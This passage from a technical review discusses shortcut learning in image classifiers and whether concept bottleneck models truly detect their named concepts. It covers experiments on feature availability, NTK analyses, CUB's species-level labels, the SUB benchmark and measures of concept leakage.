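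*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains such failures by a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the class, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A faint mark behind the ear that every fox and no other animal has would be perfectly predictive but have low availability.

### Cues that predict the class equally well

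Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation each identified the class. One class might contain only small red squares at one angle, and another only large blue triangles at a different angle. A network could therefore reach 100% accuracy using any one of the four cues.

Scimeca and colleagues tested a network on every combination of cues, including large red squares and small blue triangles, to find out which cue it had learned. For each cue, they counted how often the network's answer matched that cue. With three classes, a network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue.

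A simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer gave nearly the same figures as those. A ResNet also relied mostly on colour, but size, shape and orientation had some influence, in that order. The results varied little over ten runs with different starting weights. When the researchers left colour out, size became the main cue. Since all the cues were equally stable, differences in stability can't explain the order of preference.

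On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so they probably also used some unlabelled feature.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to complexity. For each cue in the drawings, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn to sort the training images by that cue with less than 1% error. The smallest network had about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers) for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. They argue that a simple rule corresponds to more settings of a network's weights than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

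They tested this by randomly shifting the weights of networks that relied on a particular cue, then retraining the networks. As the shifts grew, networks that had relied on shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour, while those that had relied on colour kept doing so. This fits the argument, but the match with complexity rests on only four cues. The complexity measure is also close to a measure of availability, since it is based on how easily a ResNet learns the cue.

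Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that the order in which networks learn features is partly predictable before training. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Even in networks with random weights, a linear classifier could read all three features from the upper layers, colour most accurately and texture least. They then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the class perfectly. In both architectures they tried, colour ended up much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture.

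The losing feature sometimes became harder to read from the network than it had been before training, an effect called feature suppression. Training can therefore weaken a network's representation of a concept even when that concept is present in every member of a class and in no member of any other class.

How well a feature predicted the class did matter in these experiments. When one feature predicted the class perfectly and a second matched it only some of the time, training always made the first easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. The second usually stayed the same or became harder to read, and became slightly easier to read only when the two features matched 90% of the time.

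### When the more predictive feature loses

Hermann and Lampinen also set a difficult feature against an easier one. Each input was a row of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained the easy feature, which a single weighted sum can detect. The other 16 contained the difficult feature, which was based on XOR ("exclusive or"). In its simplest form, XOR is the earlier odd-number rule with two inputs, so a network has to combine them. The XOR feature matched the class 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%.

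The network relied more on the XOR feature when the easy feature predicted the class poorly, but it switched to the easy feature before the two were equally reliable. It already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time and the XOR feature was right 90% of the time. With two equally common classes, those features carry about 0.28 and 0.53 bits of information about the class, so the network relied more on the feature with about half as much information.

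This experiment is better evidence of which features the network uses than the one with colours and textures, because Hermann and Lampinen made each feature uninformative in turn and measured the effect on the network's answers. They could read the XOR feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it. But the network had just 256 training examples, and more data might have made the XOR feature easier to learn.

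The easy feature also dominated the activations of a network trained to report both features, which closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy feature alone. This could be a problem for methods that discover concepts by reconstructing activations, because they may achieve a small reconstruction error by capturing only the easy features.

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. Their inputs start from two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s, which are positive on average in one class and negative in the other. The sign of the core feature matches the class 90% of the time, and the shortcut is usually less reliable. The network receives 100 numbers computed as

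x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and a_s and a_c set how strongly each feature appears. Making a_s 64 times as large as a_c adds no information, because a classifier could cancel the difference by giving the shortcut a weight 64 times smaller. It changes only the availability.

Even the best possible classifier relies partly on the shortcut, because the shortcut carries information. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the best classifier does. They scored reliance from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut.

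When each feature was 90% accurate, the networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the other feature, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. The bias increased with the number of layers. Networks without nonlinear steps had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

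In pictures, larger features can be more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the ResNet could rely on it more than on the square even if the circle was less predictive. This may help explain why classifiers often depend on the background, which usually fills more of a photograph than the object does.

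A similar effect appeared with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive of the label, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell far more than it would have for the best classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing parts of the background or turning it grey all improved accuracy on these images.

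The bird experiment has a weakness that the artificial inputs avoid. The network relies on the background more than its predictivity justifies, and Hermann and colleagues first infer from this that the background is more available. Without other evidence, "availability" would only be a name for the unexplained reliance. The changes to the background help because each one tests a specific reason why a background might be easy to use.

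### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel offers a way to measure availability from the network itself. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the network's output for x changes with each weight. If K is large and positive, a training step that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other.

An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the training inputs that the network learns independently of other such patterns. Its eigenvalue, λ, determines how fast. In a very wide network trained to minimise squared error, the kernel hardly changes during training, and the error remaining in a pattern after time t is

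e^(−ηλt) × (the error at the start),

where η is the learning rate. If one pattern has an eigenvalue four times as large as another's, only 1/16 of its error remains when half of the other's does. The leading eigenfunctions are those with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns first.

Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to study very wide networks with one hidden layer. They prove that availability creates no bias in a linear network. With ReLU units, which turn negative values into 0, the network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

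a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where μ is the distance of each class average from 0. If the values within each class have a standard deviation of 1, a feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less reliable feature then needs to be only 1.24 times as strong to win. A feature that is right 60% of the time needs to be about five times as strong.

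These figures illustrate the trade-off but shouldn't be taken as predictions. The proof approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes that values vary very little within each class. If values varied that little, both features would be right almost every time.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of small variation and find that even a linear network can be biased. They treat the training inputs as clusters. In the simplest case, where the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, each cluster has its own eigenfunction, with

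eigenvalue = V + πm² and final weight = πm / (V + πm²).

Here π is the cluster's share of the training inputs, m is the distance of its centre from 0, and V is the average variance within clusters. The sign of the final weight depends on the class.

Suppose one cluster contains 45% of the images and another 5%, with m equal to 1 for both. If V is 0.01, the eigenvalues are 0.46 and 0.06, so the network learns the larger cluster much faster, but the final weights are similar (0.98 and 0.83). If V is 1, the eigenvalues are 1.45 and 1.05, so the network learns the two clusters at more similar speeds, but the final weights are 0.31 and 0.05. How much faster a network learns one feature than another therefore does not determine how much their final weights differ.

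In this model, how early a network learns a feature depends on the number of training images that share it, not on the proportion of its class that has it. A concept present in every member of a very small class is perfectly stable but still belongs to a small cluster.

For real networks, Lim and colleagues measure the availability of a labelling by how closely it matches the leading eigenfunctions:

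availability = Σ_i [λ_i / √(Σ_j λ_j²)] × cos²(v_i, g),

where g is the list of labels and v_i gives the values of eigenfunction i on the same images. They looked at how a trained ResNet classified each group of test images and wrote down a "shortcut label" that matched its usual answers. In a collection of birds with land or water backgrounds, this label was "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. It matched the true labels on 98.7% of the training images.

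The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels, but the evidence from photographs is weak. With the usual training objective, the difference in availability was 0.015 ± 0.045 for the birds and 0.020 ± 0.016 for a collection of faces. It was clearer for handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the class, at 0.098 ± 0.013. The network's answers matched the shortcut labels only slightly more often than the true labels, about 83% versus 82% of the time for birds and 95.3% versus 95.1% for faces.

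Earlier training can reverse the result. In images of cats and dogs where colour usually indicated the species, colour had higher availability than the true label in a network that started from random weights. In a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label had higher availability, and the network relied on it more. Availability therefore depends on both the feature and the network.

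The availability measure also failed in one test. Lim and colleagues made the birds smaller and trained a network from random weights. Its answers matched the background more closely than they matched the true labels, yet the background had lower availability than the true labels. The network had first learned to call every bird a land bird, which was right 78% of the time, and the true labels were closer to that answer than the background was. Availability also rose as the shortcut became more predictive, so this measure doesn't separate availability from predictiveness as cleanly as Hermann and colleagues did with artificial data.

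### A threshold for consistent categories

The strongest case for consistency comes from deep linear networks, which are much simpler and have several layers but no nonlinear steps. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies networks of this kind that receive an item, such as a canary, and learn to output its properties, such as being able to fly.

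Saxe and colleagues divide the associations between items and properties into modes, each linking a group of items with a group of properties. A mode of strength s takes a time of roughly

(τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

to learn, where τ sets the time scale and ε is the mode's small starting value. A mode that is twice as strong takes little more than half the time. Broad distinctions, such as animals and plants, usually have stronger modes than narrow ones, such as birds and fish, so the network learns them first. In a network with only one layer of weights, all modes take about the same time.

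Now suppose that a category is hidden in noisy data. It contains K_o of the N_o items and has K_f characteristic properties out of N_f. Each of these properties occurs with probability p in members of the category, while everything else in the data occurs with probability q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. Above 1, it learns the category more accurately as C increases.

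A category might have 40 items and 40 properties, among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the first factor is 1 and C is 1.26, so the network learns the category. If p falls to 0.5, C falls to 0.71 and the network does not learn it. If p rises to 0.9, C rises to 3.9. Consistency within the category matters only relative to everything else, since the formula uses p − q.

Saxe and colleagues consider properties that are more common inside the category, but their formula squares the difference, so it would also count consistent absence. If no members have a property that half of the other items have, the first factor is 1. If only 5% of the other items have it, the factor is about 0.05. An absence is therefore useful only when the property is fairly common among the other items, as with the missing spaniel snout measured against an average dog.

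This result supports the idea that networks learn consistent features more easily, but the model leaves out much of what makes some features more available than others. Every property is either 0 or 1, so none is stronger than another, and no property requires a nonlinear combination of inputs. The network also receives an item and outputs its properties, which is the reverse of what an image classifier does. The threshold applies to a whole category with many shared properties, not to a single concept such as a red coat.

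### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explanations often rely on the assumption that a network learns concepts first and then uses them to recognise the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts are easier to learn than the classes. They trained a linear classifier to recognise each concept from the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet. For the classes, they used the results of the complete networks they wanted to explain.

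They scored both by average precision, which is high when images that contain the concept or belong to the class rank near the top. Rare concepts usually score lower than common ones, so they adjusted every score as if the concept or class occurred in one image in 365. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for kinds of scene. For bird photographs, adjusted to one image in 200, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

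They also looked at the five most important concepts in explanations of ten randomly chosen scenes. The explanations came from a method that builds each class's weights out of concept directions. Four of the scenes were:

| Scene | Score (%) | Concepts and their scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
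| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |
| Indoor store | 20.4 | shanties 72.5, patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |

For each of the ten scenes, at least one concept was harder to learn than the scene itself, and for bathrooms and kitchens, all five concepts were. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a concept must be easy to learn to be part of a correct explanation, but that being easy to learn is not enough. Shanties, for example, are easy to recognise but are an odd explanation for an indoor store.

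The "necessary" part doesn't follow, because several unreliable cues can add up to a reliable answer. Suppose bathrooms make up half of all the images. Five fixtures each occur in 90% of bathrooms and 10% of other rooms, independently of one another within each kind of room. The network has a noisy signal for each fixture that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. Each signal then matches the class with probability

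0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78,

and a majority vote of the five is right about 93% of the time. But no classifier that reads these signals can recognise any one fixture more than 90% of the time, even if someone tells it which images are bathrooms. Every fixture is harder to recognise than the class, although the network uses nothing else.

Noisy labels can also make a concept look harder to learn than it is. Suppose 200 photographs show a countertop but the annotators marked only a random half of them. A classifier that ranked all 200 above every other photograph would have an average precision of only about 50% before any adjustment. The bird collection is known to have noisy labels, and some researchers reduce the noise by giving every bird of a species the same labels. Label noise could account for part of the gap between concepts and classes, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not measure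 how much.

The comparison also favours the classes, because the networks had learned to recognise them directly, while the concept classifiers were linear and used activations from a network trained for another purpose. Some concepts had just over ten positive examples. The researchers also tried activations from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference, which answers part of this objection. But a linear classifier may still miss information that the network uses, as Huang and Chang found in the middle layers of their counting network.

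Low scores are harder to interpret for small objects. A screen door may occupy a small part of a photograph, and its signal may be weak once the network has averaged its activations over all the regions. The network could still use that weak signal together with others. But networks tended to rely less on smaller objects in the experiments with circles and squares, so the low score for "screen door" gives some reason to doubt that it matters much.

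Partial cues can make the proposed explanation wrong in another way. A network might respond to curved white porcelain, which helps it recognise bathrooms but doesn't reliably distinguish a toilet from a washbasin. The low score for "toilet" would then rightly suggest that the label is wrong, even though the network responds to part of the toilet. But a noisy signal for toilets could also produce a low score. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to change the toilet and the porcelain separately and see which change affects the "bathroom" score.

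## Whether a concept score tracks the concept or the class

If every training image of a crow has the label "black wing", a network can predict that label by recognising the crow, without using the wing. The explanation "crow, because of the black wing" then gets the order wrong, because the network recognised the crow first and predicted the black wing from it.

When each concept label depends only on the class, a table with one row per class reproduces all the labels. Even perfect concept accuracy then shows only that a model can identify the class, and a model that often gets the class wrong can still score nearly as high. Suppose a model picks the right species for 75% of bird photographs, and the wrong species it picks share 85% of their concept labels with the right one. Looking up the concepts of the predicted species gives a concept accuracy of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.85, or about 96%.

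A network can use this shortcut when stability is perfect, but it doesn't have to. Many species have black wings, and one detector for black wings may be easier to learn than detectors for all of those species. Experiments are needed to show whether a network learns the concept or the species.

### Majority labels for birds

Most of the experiments use CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one crowdworker, who was not a bird expert, recorded which of 312 attributes it showed. Koh and colleagues considered these labels too noisy to use directly, since one worker might call a belly red and another rufous (reddish brown). They took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", every crow photograph got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species.

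*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) continues this practice, using the same species labels and a collection of animal photographs whose 85 attributes also describe whole classes.

Suppose a branch hides a crow's wings in a photograph, but the label still marks "black wing" as present. The usual training penalty for a present concept is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for that concept. A model that searches for a black wing, finds none and gives a probability of 0.05 gets a penalty of 3.0, while one that recognises the crow from its head and gives 0.98 gets a penalty of only 0.02. Training on this photograph therefore rewards the model for inferring "black wing" from the species instead of looking for the wing.

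Such photographs appear to be common. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, checked 17 attributes and found that workers had recorded an attribute in only 57.5% of the photographs whose species label marked it as present.

### An audit of accuracy on CUB

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* found that the species labels matched the workers' labels in about 82% of cases across all 112 attributes. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain about raised this to 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had recorded an attribute that the species label marked as absent, so hidden parts are not the main reason for the mismatch. Disagreements of this kind can happen when only the males of a species have the attribute, or when the worker makes a mistake.

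Bottleneck models match the species labels about 95% of the time. The researchers argue that a model following the evidence in each photograph would match only 82%, so the rest must come from recognising the species. This slightly overstates the case, because some of the disagreements between workers and the species labels are workers' mistakes. A model that correctly detected a black wing would match the species label even where the worker had not. A model following the evidence would therefore probably match more than 82% of the time, but we can't tell from these labels how much more.

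The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' labels alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models that start from photographs often exceed 70%. Some of the extra information in those models' concept scores may be legitimate, since a yes-or-no label for "yellow" leaves out the shade.

To find where the rest came from, they limited how much of each 224-pixel-wide photograph a concept score could depend on. They trained the concept predictors on species labels, froze them, and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores.

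| Area available to each local feature | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Much of the species information evidently came from outside a small patch. But the smaller areas also made the concepts themselves harder to predict, because a small patch can't show the shape of a whole wing. The researchers add that changing the network may have changed more than the area.

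Training the 33-pixel model to predict species and concepts together raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The concept scores became more useful for identifying the species even though they matched the concepts they were named after less often.

Even a small patch can be in the wrong place. The researchers checked how often the 33-pixel model's strongest patch for a concept was within about 34 pixels of the right part of the bird:

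| Part of the bird | Trained on species labels (%) | Trained on labels for each photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Legs | 3 | 4 |

With species labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail. This also inflates the 80% for the head, because a model that always used the head would use the right place for every head concept. Labels for each photograph reduced the problem, but the model still rarely used the right place for tails and legs.

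Blurring parts of the photographs gave similar results. The model tested was a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the part a concept describes lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034, 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the prediction depended on the part even though the concept score barely did.

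### Birds with one attribute changed

A more direct test is to change one attribute of a bird and keep its species. Bader and colleagues did this with an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. Requesting a blue jay with a yellow crown produced an ordinary blue jay, so they generated the blue jay together with a second bird on which a yellow crown was easier to draw. Both pictures started from the same noise, and at each step the method averaged the two noise estimates wherever they were close. It gradually loosened this link so that the pictures could diverge, and discarded the second picture at the end.

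SUB contains 38,400 generated pictures covering 768 combinations of a species and a new attribute. The combinations come from 33 species that the generator drew reliably and 45 attributes that a vision-language model could recognise in real photographs. The generator produced 500 pictures for each of the 1,485 possible combinations. Only the 50 in which the vision-language model was most confident of the new attribute were kept, and combinations with too few good pictures were dropped. People then checked 40 pictures per attribute, which led to further removals.

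The table compares how often people and models predicted the new attribute with how often they still predicted the attribute it replaced. The first four rows are ordinary concept bottleneck models, in which the class labels influence the concept scores only under joint training.

| Training | New attribute (%) | Replaced attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, species labels | 40.8 | 48.4 |
| Joint, species labels | 34.3 | 46.0 |
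| Independent, labels for each photograph | 32.8 | 26.4 |
| Joint, labels for each photograph | 27.1 | 32.9 |
| CEM, species labels | 45.7 | 12.8 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 |

With species labels, both ordinary models predicted the removed attribute more often than the new one, as one would expect if they were partly recognising the species. Labels for each photograph reversed this difference in independent training and roughly halved it in joint training. Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. That result is less informative, because a model that rarely predicts any attribute will also fall below 50%, whatever it bases its predictions on.

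The CEM looks much better by this comparison, but a later test did not reproduce its success. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) ran SUB on six bottleneck models, including a CEM. All six predicted the replaced attribute more often (39% to 50% of the time) than the new one (28% to 34%), although five had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on real photographs.

Species labels can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP and similar models, which don't learn from CUB's labels, also did much worse than people when Bader and colleagues tested them. For each picture, a model had to choose one of the possible attributes of a part, such as a crown colour, or none. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for random guessing.

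### Whether the right region matters

Hiding part of an image tests whether a concept score depends on the right region. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) blacked out parts of the birds in CUB images. Covering the relevant part changed the concept prediction by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail colour. The difference was larger for everyday scenes (0.144 against 0.095), where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons.

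Concept predictors can depend on the wrong region even when it contains no useful information. Raman and colleagues generated pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position did not help predict the shapes elsewhere. Their deepest models predicted every concept correctly, yet an attacker could completely reverse the prediction for one shape by changing only the rest of the picture. These changes were unlike anything in the training pictures, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the results for the covered birds.

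Heat maps are less conclusive. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of a concept's positive attribution fell within the right region. On CUB, one attribution method gave averages of 26% to 40% across the six models, while another gave 53% to 68% for the same models.

Training can correct much of this if people mark where each concept appears. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* describes a model whose training raises a concept's activations inside the marked region and lowers them outside. The training also penalises the model unless disturbing that region lowers the concept score more than disturbing another part of the object. On CUB, the model located 98.4% of concepts correctly, compared with 56.2% for the best of twelve other bottleneck models. Without the region training, the same network located only 17.8%, although its species accuracy was nearly the same (86.2% against 85.9%).

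The model was trained directly for location, and the test was lenient, since it counted a peak as correct if the 90-pixel window around it touched the right region. Removing regions is therefore a better test of whether the score depends on them. Removing the right region lowered the concept score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the collection, while removing other regions lowered it by at most 0.21. Without the penalty for disturbed regions, removing the right region lowered the score by only 0.10 to 0.84.

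### Concepts that appear together

A concept score can also track another concept. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a CUB photograph, and their model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of the three.

They studied the cause with generated scenes of 3D shapes, varying how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) appeared together. They then tested the models on scenes where the two shapes appeared independently. Accuracy for the torus stayed high, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation in training reached about 0.9. When the shapes had always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. An ordinary test set, with the same correlation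 as the training scenes, did not reveal the problem.

Raman and colleagues give a bound on how well other concepts can substitute for the one a score is named after. Suppose s other concept values each predict it with an error of at most α, and each occurs in at least a share β of the images. The error can then be as low as

α + (1 − β)^s,

where the second term is the chance that none of the other values occurs, if they occur independently. With five such values, each occurring in half the images and having an error of 5%, the total is about 0.05 + 0.03, or 8%. A model could thus predict the concept correctly 92% of the time without ever detecting it.

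Giving more weight to images that contain only one of two correlated concepts helps separate the concepts. In Heidemann and colleagues' experiments, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% when the correlation was 0.94. But it can't separate a black wing from a crow when every crow has the label "black wing", because there are no exceptions to give more weight to.

Raman and colleagues found that concept scores depended less on irrelevant differences between images when the training data included more combinations of concepts. CUB's 112 attributes have 2¹¹² possible combinations, but giving every image of a species the same concept labels limits the training data to at most 200 combinations.

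### Concepts learned from other images

Some methods learn the concepts from a different collection of images to avoid labelling the task's own. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this with generated pictures of objects whose shape, colour and texture are known. The researchers learned the concepts from pictures that looked very different, such as abstract patterns for "striped". Concept accuracy was 98% on pictures of that kind but 77% on the objects.

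Class accuracy did not reveal the problem. A head trained on the faulty concept scores still classified 100% of the objects correctly, because it could learn to use the scores whatever they represented. When the researchers replaced the head with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts, accuracy fell to 21%.

Replacing the named concept directions with an equal number of random ones gave nearly the same class accuracy on a collection of everyday photographs with 100 classes. This is partly because, when the activations vary in only m independent ways, m random weighted sums are generally enough to reconstruct them, and a head can then classify the images as before.

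Concept accuracy can mislead too. When an object detector supplied the concept labels, the resulting predictor had a concept accuracy of 85%, but the correct rule, applied to its predictions, classified only 4% of objects correctly, barely better than guessing among 36 classes. The detector often failed to find concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one object, so a predictor can miss many of the present ones and still get most labels right.

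The researchers propose a warning measure that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the two collections apart and compute

divergence ≈ 2(1 − 2ε),

where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the collections are indistinguishable and 2 if the classifier is always right. It had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. This test used four sets of generated pictures, though, and two collections of real photographs may nearly always be easy to tell apart, which would make the measure less useful.

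### The case for species labels

Majority voting removes random mistakes effectively. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently, and a species has 30 photographs, fewer than one in a thousand majority votes will be wrong. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that voting improves performance but warns that it can harm fairness, since it gives every minority within a class the majority's label.

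The CUB audit gives some support to species labels. An ordinary bottleneck model trained on them matched the workers' labels for individual photographs 81.1% of the time, slightly more often than a model trained on the workers' labels (80.0%). But looking up the labels for the correct species would match about 82% of the time, so even a test on individual photographs may not distinguish a model that detects concepts from one that recognises species.

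Labelling species also takes less work than labelling photographs. An expert could label 112 attributes for 200 species with 22,400 decisions. Labelling every photograph takes about 1.3 million decisions, or about 730 hours at two seconds each. If three people label each photograph so that a vote can remove mistakes, it takes nearly 4 million decisions, or about 2,200 hours. Photograph labels should also distinguish "absent" from "not visible", as CUB's original records do, so that training can ignore a hidden wing instead of treating it as a wing of the wrong colour.

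Using CUB's existing labels for each photograph lowered species accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2% for the ordinary bottleneck model and from 76.9% to 67.5% for the CEM. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from noisier labels and how much from losing the species shortcut.

Detailed labels for a small share of images may be enough to make a model base its concept scores on the right image regions more often. The region-trained model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* needed concept labels and marked regions for only 5% of its training images, or a few hundred photographs on CUB. It still located concepts correctly 29.3 percentage points more often than the best of the other models.

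Nearly all crows have black wings, so even if every label is correct, a model can still predict black wings from the crow whenever the wing is visible. Separating the concept from the class requires both correct labels and images of crows with wings of other colours. Bader and colleagues generated such images for testing, and an image generator could also supply them for training.

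## Whether a concept bottleneck relies on its concepts

A concept score can match its label in every image and still carry information about the class that the label doesn't contain. This is called leakage, and the head of a concept bottleneck model may rely on the extra information instead of the concept. One test is to replace the predicted concept scores with the true values, run the head again, and see whether class accuracy rises.

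Koh and colleagues introduced this kind of intervention as a way for experts to correct a model. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical measures reduced the root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained with very little weight on the concept errors (λ = 0.01), supplying the true values slightly increased the error.

### How a true value can make a prediction worse

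Suppose a model has to tell crows from blackbirds, and both have black wings. Its score for "black wing" is 0.9 for every crow and 0.7 for every blackbird. Both scores are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The head computes

crow's lead = 10 × (score − 0.8),

which is +1 for crows and −1 for blackbirds, so class accuracy is also 100%. An expert now confirms that the wings are black and sets both scores to 1. The lead becomes +2 for every bird, the model calls them all crows, and accuracy falls to 50% if the two species are equally common.

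Independent training avoids this because the head is trained on the true concept values, so it can't learn to use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the head also removes the difference. Either way, the model can then distinguish these two species only if it has another concept that differs between them.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage in the same units as the earlier example of stable and discriminative concepts, by how much one quantity tells us about another. Let c_i be the true label of concept i, ĉ_i its predicted score and y the class. I(a; b) is the information that a carries about b, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything. Concepts-task leakage is

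CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

In the crow example, the true label carries no information about the species, while the score carries one bit. H(y) is also one bit, so CTL is 1, the maximum.

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two concept scores carry about each other:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

If black wings and hooked bills occur independently but their scores rise and fall together, ICL is positive. Both measures are averages over the concepts.

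CTL can miss leakage. A score that poorly detects its concept loses information about the class, and this loss can hide the information it gains from leakage. CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals.

To show that accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a separate head trained on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own head when given the true concepts. On three artificial datasets, the results were:

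| Data | Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Class accuracy (%) | Intervention score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Table of numbers | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| Flat shapes | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Flat shapes | Raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
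| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 67.4 |

The last model predicted every concept and class correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 33% when it was given the true concepts. In each pair, the leakage measures correctly identified the model that did worse.

Across many models on eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on all eight. ICL's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five. An earlier measure, which trains extra networks to predict one concept from another's score, did worse than CTL on all eight datasets but better than ICL on three. Both CTL and ICL had their lowest correlations on photographs of skin lesions, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score.

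Parisini and colleagues point out that a fall in accuracy in the intervention test is good evidence of leakage, but a rise doesn't rule it out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore adds a second test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so if the model still predicts the class better than chance, the concept scores must be carrying information other than the concepts. Neither test showed any sign of leakage in the paper's own model. A label-free model, whose head uses continuous concept scores, leaked strongly, and its accuracy fell sharply when it received the true concept values.

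### Why models leak

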